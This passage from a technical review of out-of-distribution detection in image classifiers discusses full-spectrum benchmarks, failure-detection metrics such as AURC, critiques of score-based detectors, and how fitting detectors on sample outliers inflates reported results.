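| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 6.7 |

ASH's two-point lead over MSP disappears. GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, goes from three points behind MSP to two points ahead. On far-OOD images, ASH still has a large lead over MSP, 86.7% to 72.3%.

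These averages understate the problem, because nearly half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test are ordinary. The AUROC of a pooled set is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts. With 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 altered ones, MSP's scores of 76.0% on the ordinary images and 60.8% overall imply about 47% on the altered ones. MSP therefore ranks an altered picture of a known object as more anomalous than a picture of an unknown object slightly more than half the time. This fits the below-chance results for sketches against ImageNet-OOD.

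MOS holds up best on the altered images, at about 60% by the same calculation. It sorts the categories into broad groups and trains the network to recognise when an image belongs to no category in a group. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for full-spectrum work, though it is three points worse than MSP on ordinary photographs.

Data augmentation helped more clearly here than in the standard test. The best near-OOD result in the study, 69.7%, came from a classifier trained with AugMix and SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each category. SHE scored 61.2% without AugMix. All six augmentation techniques improved both SHE and MSP on near-OOD images, probably because training on altered images makes other altered images less different from the training data. On far-OOD images, AugMix left SHE's score unchanged at about 83%, and every technique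 lowered GradNorm's score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still lose a lot of accuracy in this test. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) presents OCO, a detector that divides an image into parts, predicts a category for each, and considers which categories tend to appear together. With DINOv2 features, its average AUROC over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets falls from 87.8% in the standard test to 77.4% in the full-spectrum test. Both scores are the highest among the ten methods compared.

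OCO's average falls from 76.7% to 62.9% on the two near-OOD sets. This is close to GradNorm's score on a ResNet-50 and well below that of AugMix with SHE. The classifiers differ, so the detectors can't be compared directly, but there is no sign that near-OOD detection has become easier since 2023.

Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining with DINOv2 helps. Zhang and colleagues reported that a classifier built on DINOv2 consistently beat an ordinary one of the same size, including in the full-spectrum test. In the OCO paper, scoring images by their largest logit gave a full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of 58.4% with an ordinary vision transformer and 55.1% with DINOv2. Both teams trained a linear layer on DINOv2's features, though possibly with different settings.

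Guglielmo and Masana propose RAS, which sorts the values in an image's feature vector and replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training data. On near-OOD images, RAS scores slightly higher than MSP in the standard test (76.8% against 76.0%) but lower in the full-spectrum test (57.3% against 60.8%).

The difficulty also appears outside ImageNet. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) ran a full-spectrum test on remote-sensing images with 94 known categories. It concluded that existing detectors are highly sensitive to covariate shift and often label known categories as OOD.

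One weakness of OpenOOD is that it alters only the known objects. The unknown ones remain ordinary photographs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can recognise that a drawing shows something unfamiliar. ImageNet-FS-X, from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divides ImageNet's labels into known and unknown and applies the same division to the altered versions of the dataset.

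### The case for flagging altered pictures

Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors should accept the altered images because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something new. They add that a system often withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so a system whose detector flags every blurred image would lose the benefit of a classifier made robust to blur.

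That second argument assumes that the classifier can still label blurred images correctly. Adding the altered images lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4%, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the altered images correctly. To do well under full-spectrum scoring, a detector must therefore accept more than 30,000 images that the classifier mislabels.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), by contrast, argues that detectors should flag covariate shifts because they can make a network's output unreliable. Its experiments tune OpenOOD's detectors on new categories in the usual way, then test whether they also detect altered images of known categories. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counts ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as OOD, and compares its method with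 detectors from OpenOOD's code library.

The same ImageNet-R drawings are in-distribution (ID) in one benchmark and out-of-distribution (OOD) in another, sometimes with the same detector code. A detector that gives drawings higher OOD scores than photographs 80% of the time gets an AUROC of 80% in the benchmark where drawings are OOD, but this counts as a fault in the other. Flagging every altered picture would also reject correct answers, because about a third of those pictures were labeled correctly.

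### Scoring detectors by the classifier's mistakes

Failure detection avoids the dispute over what counts as an outlier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) starts from the purpose that most OOD detection papers state in their introductions, which is to catch a classifier's errors before they do harm. But those papers then test whether an image came from another dataset.

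Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it is shown an unfamiliar kind of ape, it is easy to check whether it answered "ape", but people can disagree about whether the image is an outlier. They also criticise the usual choice of tests. Research on misclassification mostly uses images like those in training, while OOD research uses new categories, so neither usually tests known categories under the changed conditions that a deployed classifier would often encounter.

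They propose measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It sorts the images from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the top image, the top two, the top three and so on. If $e_i$ is 1 when the classifier gets the $i$-th image wrong and 0 otherwise, the average of those error rates over $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

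A lower AURC is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If that image has the lowest confidence, the error rates over the one, two, three and four most confident images are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is their average, 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52.

Unlike AUROC, AURC takes the classifier's accuracy into account. This matters when a method changes the classifier, because adding mistakes that are easy to spot can improve its failure-detection AUROC. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right, had a better AUROC than MSP averaged over 50 runs with dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and MSP with dropout had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073).

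The study used six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue images and BREEDS, a dataset drawn from ImageNet. It tested digital distortions, new categories and sub-class shift, in which an image shows a new variety of a known category, like the unfamiliar ape. In tests with new categories, Jaeger and colleagues left out images from known categories that the classifier had mislabelled, to keep the focus on the new categories.

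These are some of the results with a pretrained vision transformer, given as AURC multiplied by 1,000. The rows are not comparable because AURC also depends on how many images the classifier is bound to get wrong.

| Test | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Wildlife, sub-class shift | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 105 | 120 | 159 |
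| CIFAR-100, distorted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Wildlife, new categories | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new categories | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 as new categories | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

MSP is best in the first five rows and Mahalanobis in the last two. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, and that OOD methods did better only in a few cases, mainly when the new images were very different from the known ones.

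"The softmax baseline" in that conclusion covers two methods, plain MSP and MSP with dropout, and neither is always better. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, dropout improved a convolutional network's score from 289 to 269. On tissue images under sub-class shift, it worsened the transformer's score from 62.5 to 304. An engineer would have to choose between them in advance. The study did not include ASH, ReAct or nearest neighbours, but the later work on ImageNet-OOD is consistent with its conclusion. In that work, MSP beat the largest logit when misclassified images counted as images to reject.

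MSP may even perform better than many papers report. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a very confident classifier can produce probabilities so close to one that they round to exactly one. The detector can then no longer rank those images. At the usual 32-bit precision, this happened for 82% of CIFAR-10 images with the vision transformer and cut the AUROC for detecting its mistakes from 94.9% to 85.9%. The convolutional networks were less confident and lost very little. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the probabilities.

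### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that no improvement to the scoring rule can make a classifier a reliable OOD detector. In their view, OOD detection should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. But a classifier learns features that separate its own categories, and nothing in its training favors features that distinguish those categories from everything else.

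The Mahalanobis distance and related scores measure how unusual an input's features are, while MSP, the largest logit and the energy score measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign. Both kinds of score can misidentify OOD inputs, because an unknown object can have ordinary features and get a confident label, and a known object can have unusual features or fit several labels. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors using these scores will make some errors no matter how much researchers refine them.

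In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. To recognise a cat, the network had only needed to tell animals from vehicles. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 53.7%. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

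To test how much information larger networks contain, they then trained a linear probe to separate ID from OOD features in ImageNet classifiers and treated the probe's remaining error as irreducible. With a very large DINOv2 model and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown set, that error was still more than five points of AUROC.

A linear probe can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for the error. Some of it may also come from mislabelled images, because the images in ImageNet-OOD were reviewed quickly. The experiment still shows that a lot of OOD information is missing or hard to extract.

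Part of the remaining error comes from features that are irrelevant to the comparison. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, using the OOD test data to choose the number that worked best. This improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing which unknown objects will appear.

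Detectors based on uncertainty separated ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier is right to be unsure about these photographs, but they are ordinary in-distribution images. Conversely, predictions for the "striped" category of Textures were so confident that every detector performed close to chance.

The striped example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Textures contains some in-distribution objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra among the striped images, so some of the confident predictions may have been correct.

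A text experiment has a similar problem. It used the language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on examples from SNLI. SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, but its sentences are based on image captions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID examples, the detector also accepted at least 95% of the SNLI examples. The experiment counted these as errors, although by the full-spectrum standard the detector should have accepted them.

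Li and colleagues prefer classifiers that cope with mild covariate shifts. Designers build networks to give the same prediction when an object moves or changes slightly, and Li and colleagues point out that using those predictions to detect such changes works against that design.

### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues tested several remedies and found that none removes the mismatch. Summing the Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped on Textures but gave no clear benefit on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When the features of known and unknown objects overlap, both scores fail, because the network computes the logits used for MSP from those same features.

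Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the CIFAR-10 tests, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten points on altered or differently sourced images of the same categories. Training this way can therefore improve results on the standard detection test while making the classifier worse at recognising, for example, a drawing of a dog.

Another popular approach estimates the uncertainty in a model's parameters, for instance by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulates, because fewer parameter settings remain plausible, but unknown objects do not become rarer. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, such a detector got worse with more training data, until it performed about as well as one without the uncertainty estimate.

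Generative models seem to address the question directly, since they estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training data. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A model of the training data supplies only the denominator, the density of ID data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and OOD numbers from one centred on two. A model with the correct centre, zero, gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be ID. A wrong model centred far to the left gives numbers lower density the farther right they are, which ranks them in the best possible order here. The correct model's AUROC works out at about 86% and the wrong one's at about 92%.

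Li and colleagues also found this with real features. When they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the training data less well, its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. This adds a more general reason for the failures Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow, which is that even a perfect density model provides only one of the ratio's two terms.

### Is an imperfect signal still useful?

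A detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what its users want to know. Li and colleagues concede that these methods sometimes achieve reasonable results, that MSP is still highly competitive, and that pretraining on many categories generally helps. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unknown objects better. When the largest logit, one of the criticized scores, was used for detection, the share of ImageNet-OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 80% on a ResNet-50 to 45% on the largest DINOv2 model. This is a large improvement, though 45% is still too high for a safety guarantee.

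Their argument also makes an alternative hard to find. Estimating the missing term of the ratio requires assuming what unknown inputs look like, and they call a representative "anything else" category unrealistic for tasks such as driving. They recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but do not offer one that works.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the use. For sending a classifier's likely mistakes to a human reviewer, the classifier's uncertainty is close to the right thing to measure, and Jaeger and colleagues found that MSP measures it about as well as any method they tested. But MSP gives no warning when a network confidently labels a dog as a truck, which is when a driver relying on that network would most need one.

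## 2018 to 2026: detectors fitted on sample outliers

Researchers cannot list every unknown input in advance, but they can collect sample outliers and fit a detector to them. Some use the samples to choose one or two settings, and others use them to train a whole network. In either case, the detector may learn what those particular outliers look like and do worse on other kinds, and a test that uses the same kind of outliers will not show this.

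### Settings chosen on the test outliers

ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the pixel shift. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes on them, and kept the values with the lowest FPR95 (the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when 95% of ID images pass). It then tested the detector on the rest of the same dataset. No image was used for both tuning and testing, but the detector could have different settings for cropped scenes than for noise. A deployed detector can't choose settings to suit an unknown object it hasn't yet detected.

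The ODIN paper argued that the choice of tuning dataset hardly mattered, and gave figures in an appendix. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ODIN wrongly accepted 8.1% of cropped LSUN images when tuned on that dataset and 13.8% when tuned on any of the six others. For iSUN, another set of scenes, the share doubled from 6.3% to 12.6% when ODIN was tuned on cropped LSUN. MSP accepted 39.3% of cropped LSUN and 37.2% of iSUN, so ODIN kept most of its advantage over MSP. However, the datasets were not very independent, since they included the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files, which share the same resizing fault.

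Lee and colleagues objected to ODIN's tuning because OOD samples are often unavailable beforehand, and they reported that the Mahalanobis detector could be tuned without them. Yet their standard procedure combines distances from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. Lee and Kang note that this regression used OOD images and produced separate weights for each OOD dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID, combining layers raised the share of house-number images rejected from 55% to 91%, before any perturbation was added to the images.

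The multi-layer version did badly in OpenOOD v1.5, which doesn't allow tuning on test images. Zhang and colleagues report that its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 60.4% for near-OOD images and 73.9% for far-OOD images, compared with 84.2% and 89.7% for the single-layer version. Not being tuned on test outliers may explain part of the poor result, though the test datasets and the implementation also changed.

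### A third dataset that the detector never saw

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed an early remedy, a procedure called OD-test that uses three datasets. The first is the ID data, the second supplies outliers for fitting the detector, and the third supplies different outliers for the test. For MSP, fitting only means finding the threshold that best separates the first two datasets. A more flexible detector might fit thousands of weights at this step.

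Shafaei and colleagues used two kinds of noise and seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 96-pixel photographs of STL-10. These gave 46 pairs for the usual two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. They ran more than 10,000 experiments, scoring detectors by their accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would get 50%. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, falls when a detector's threshold suits only the outliers it was fitted on.

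An ordinary neural network trained to separate the ID images from the second dataset gave the clearest result. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68% on the third. Methods with more freedom to fit the outliers generally lost the most accuracy, as one would expect from overfitting.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. More accurate classifiers did not make better detectors on average. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image beat MSP on average, although it was close to chance on the larger images. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on realistic photographs.

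Their absolute figures are probably somewhat too low because of contamination. They tested all "compatible" combinations of datasets, and the counts of 46 and 308 are consistent with excluding only one pair, in both directions. But CIFAR-10 shares categories with both STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so at least one overlapping pair seems to have stayed in. The overlap can't explain the fall from near-perfect accuracy to 68%, since most of the triplets did not involve such a pair.

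### Outlier exposure when the categories don't overlap

Shafaei and colleagues doubted that any finite sample could represent everything outside the known categories. Outlier exposure, published a few months later, relied on a very large and varied sample of outliers. It was tested on outlier datasets not used in training, which avoided the most obvious form of leakage.

The training outliers have since changed. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that researchers were advised to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, the original source for CIFAR, because it contains biased and offensive images. It uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 images for training instead. Outlier exposure scores from different years may therefore come from detectors trained on different data.

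OpenOOD v1.5 removes this difference by giving every method the same training outliers, whose categories must not appear in the test sets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet categories that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used the WordNet hierarchy to remove 203 related to CIFAR's own categories, leaving 597. The benchmark provides no training outliers for ImageNet-1K, because suitable images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

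These are the AUROCs under that rule, in percent:

| ID dataset | MSP: near | Outlier exposure: near | MSP: far | Outlier exposure: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure has the best near-OOD score of all the methods, seven points above the largest logit. On far-OOD images, several detectors fitted without outliers score higher, including nearest neighbours (82.4%) and Generalized ODIN (85.7%). Outlier exposure lowers classification accuracy by about half a point on each dataset.

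Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers and Tiny ImageNet have different categories, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, while CIFAR's images come from another collection. A network could therefore learn to give low confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, and the rule against shared categories does not prevent this.

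The ImageNet-200 result fits the same explanation. Its training outliers come from the same collection as the ID images, so the network has to separate them by content rather than source. Outlier exposure gains only 1.5 points on near-OOD images and loses about one on far-OOD images. The comparison isn't controlled, because ImageNet-200 also has larger images and more categories than CIFAR-10. And on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure gained five points on far-OOD images such as digits and textures, which look nothing like the training outliers, so the network must have learned something more general than the outliers' source. Training on outliers also greatly improved detection of real road obstacles, even though the outliers were pasted objects.

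### Holding out a whole dataset

A detector can pass a test on new images even if it has learned only to recognise the dataset they come from. Suppose a detector is fitted on half of iNaturalist, whose OOD images are photographs of plants, and tested on the other half. If it has learned to flag green leaves, it will do equally well on both halves. Because it has not memorised individual images, the usual test on held-out images will not reveal a problem, but the detector may be useless for detecting an unfamiliar tool.

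In 2026, Lee and Kang measured how much of a fitted detector's score comes from this effect. They divide the ID test images into halves $A$ and $B$ and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. The "within" protocol fits a score $\hat s$ on $A$ and $t_a$ and tests it on $B$ and $t_b$:

$$w(t)=\mathrm{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\,t_a}\mid B,\,t_b\big)$$

The hold-out protocol tests on the same images, but fits the score on the first halves of all the other OOD datasets:

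$$h(t)=\mathrm{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\,\bigcup_{u\ne t}u_a}\mid B,\,t_b\big)$$

The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of OOD datasets:

$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

If a detector scores 95% on textures after being fitted on other textures, and 80% on textures after being fitted on plants and household objects, then fitting it on textures inflated its score by 15 points.

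Lee and Kang used OpenOOD's five OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR-100. They tested 11 public ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers, and six CIFAR-100 architectures that they trained three times each. On the one ImageNet classifier shared with OpenOOD, their near-OOD score for MSP is within 0.01 points of the published figure.

They also needed a reference score with nothing to fit. For each image, their VarRatio score uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ to all the class means:

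$$S=\log\min_c d_c-\log\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

VarRatio gives an image a high OOD score if it is far from every class mean and about equally far from all of them. It is a strong reference, so the comparison does not make the fitted detectors look better than they are. VarRatio averaged 89.1% on ImageNet, compared with 82.0% for MSP and 87.3% for a recent version of the Mahalanobis detector.

### What survives on an unseen dataset

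The fits range from one constant to a neural network. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance in the score $\min_c d_c-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$. The next fits combine 13 summary numbers, such as the distance to the closest class and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest use the classifier's whole feature vector. These are the average AUROCs in percent, with "same" for the within protocol and "unseen" for the hold-out protocol:

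| What is fitted | ImageNet: same | ImageNet: unseen | CIFAR-100: same | CIFAR-100: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear, 13 summary numbers | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Network, 13 summary numbers | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| Linear, all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| Network, all features | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

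On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features appears to beat VarRatio by almost 14 points, but on a dataset it was not fitted on, it is six points worse. A user who relied on the within protocol would have replaced a fairly good detector with a worse one.

The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. The same fit has an FPR95 of 26% under the within protocol and 80% on an unseen dataset. On ImageNet the figures are 5% and 35%.

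The linear fit does better on ImageNet. It keeps about a quarter of its gain over VarRatio, which puts it 2.5 points ahead, and it beats VarRatio on all 11 classifiers. Sample outliers can therefore improve detection of other outliers, though the gain is much smaller than in the usual test.

SSB-hard is contaminated with pictures of known objects, and the scores on it are another sign that the fitted detectors recognise datasets. A detector that judged only whether a known category was present would score about 79% on SSB-hard. The linear fit averaged 98.9% over five test sets, so it scored at least 94% on SSB-hard even if its other four scores were perfect. It must therefore have rejected many pictures of known objects. Under the hold-out protocol, it lost 15 points on SSB-hard, more than on any other ImageNet test set.

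### Two controls

The inflation depended more on the fit's inputs than on its number of weights, although larger fits usually overfit more. Lee and Kang tested the effect of size by giving networks of different sizes the same 13 summary numbers. As the number of weights rose from 13 to about 540,000, inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the score on unseen datasets barely changed.

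They attribute a fitted detector's inflated results to inputs that show which known classes an image resembles. From such inputs, a detector might learn, for example, that images close to "honeycomb" and "chainlink fence" tend to be OOD. That would help on a dataset of textures and probably nowhere else.

To test the idea, they ran a linear fit on two versions of the distances to all the classes, each combined with the length of the feature vector. One version kept each distance in the position of its class. The other sorted the distances by size, which keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. Inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 when they were sorted. It was higher with class order on all 17 networks.

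The other control replaced the 13 summary numbers with 13 random combinations of the features, which can carry information about particular classes. The number of fitted weights stayed the same, but inflation rose from 1.9 to 10.9 points on ImageNet and from 4.8 to 20.4 on CIFAR-100. The random combinations detected outliers very poorly, with an AUROC of only 58% on unseen ImageNet outliers, so this comparison is less convincing on its own than the one with sorted distances.

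A detector with a more inflated score can still be the better one. On ImageNet, the detector fitted with the classes visible had a misleading reported score of 98.4%, but it reached 90.1% on unseen datasets, slightly above the sorted version's 88.9%. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 76.1% for visible classes and 80.0% for hidden ones.

### Why the inflation depends on an angle

For linear fits, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation. They treat the ID images and each OOD dataset as clouds of points with the same shape. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the centre of the ID cloud to the centre of OOD dataset $t$, measured in units that account for the spread of the clouds. A linear detector fitted on $t$ points straight along this arrow, so it separates the clouds by the arrow's full length. A detector fitted on the other datasets points along their average direction, at an angle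 $\theta_t$ to the arrow, and gets only the part of the length that lies in that direction. The difference in separation is

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

The average cosine was 0.42 for fits with access to the classes and 0.91 for fits without it. For an arrow of length two, the within protocol would give an AUROC of 92% in both cases. On an unseen dataset, it would be about 72% with a cosine of 0.42 and 90% with 0.91. Hiding the classes makes different OOD datasets lie in similar directions, because two datasets that resemble different known classes can still have the same pattern of sorted distances.

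Across 274 combinations of fit and ImageNet classifier, the predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula predicts the exact size less accurately, with measured values ranging from about three quarters to five thirds of the prediction. It also needs at least two outlier datasets, because a single one gives no angle to measure, so someone with only one still can't tell how much of a gain will carry over.

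Fitting on more datasets helps. With the classes visible, fitting on one other dataset gave an AUROC of 67.0% on unseen CIFAR-100 outliers, and fitting on five gave 76.1%. On ImageNet, going from one dataset to four raised it from 84.8% to 90.1%. In both cases, AUROC was still rising at the largest number of datasets the benchmark could provide. A much more varied collection might therefore reduce the problem further, which is the idea behind outlier exposure.

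Lee and Kang fitted scores on top of already trained classifiers. They did not test outlier exposure, which changes the classifier and its features, so their inflation figures can't simply be subtracted from outlier exposure results. They also used only two benchmarks and two kinds of fit, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

### One constant and a shared source

Many post-hoc detectors have only one or two settings, which papers now usually choose using OpenOOD's validation outliers. Lee and Kang tested this practice with the constant $\alpha$ and found that it did not inflate the score. The average change was −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100, and no ImageNet classifier's score changed by more than 0.3 points. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each test dataset, as ODIN did with its settings, inflated the score by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

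Lee and Kang acknowledge a flaw in the test. On each benchmark, OpenOOD's validation outliers come from the same source as one test set (OpenImage-O for ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR), so the constant was not chosen independently of that set. This should have little effect on the averages. Scores are typically inflated when the constant is chosen on the same dataset used for testing. If the shared set's score were inflated by the typical amount, the average would rise by about 0.1 points over five ImageNet sets and 0.3 over six CIFAR-100 sets.

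Using the same source for outliers and test images is a bigger problem for detectors that fit many weights, and for OpenOOD's group averages, which each cover only two to four test sets. For outlier exposure on CIFAR, the training outliers, the validation outliers and half of the near-OOD test are all ImageNet photographs. Taking the validation outliers from a collection not used in any test set would remove part of this overlap, and reporting scores for each dataset would make the rest visible.

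The finding about $\alpha$ may not apply to every detector with few settings. Tajwar and colleagues gained 15 points by tuning ODIN's two settings on OOD samples, but their comparison doesn't show how much of that gain would remain on another dataset.

Choosing settings from ID data alone would avoid the problem. Lee and Kang tried a recent method that does this by retraining the classifier on some of its categories and treating the others as unknown. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen constant varied about tenfold depending on which categories were left out. Copying a published constant is also risky, since the best values of $\alpha$ were 0.076 and 0.007 for two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained.

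Tuning improves this score very little. With its constant chosen on OpenOOD's validation outliers, the score beats VarRatio by 0.3 points on ImageNet and trails it by 0.1 points on CIFAR-100.
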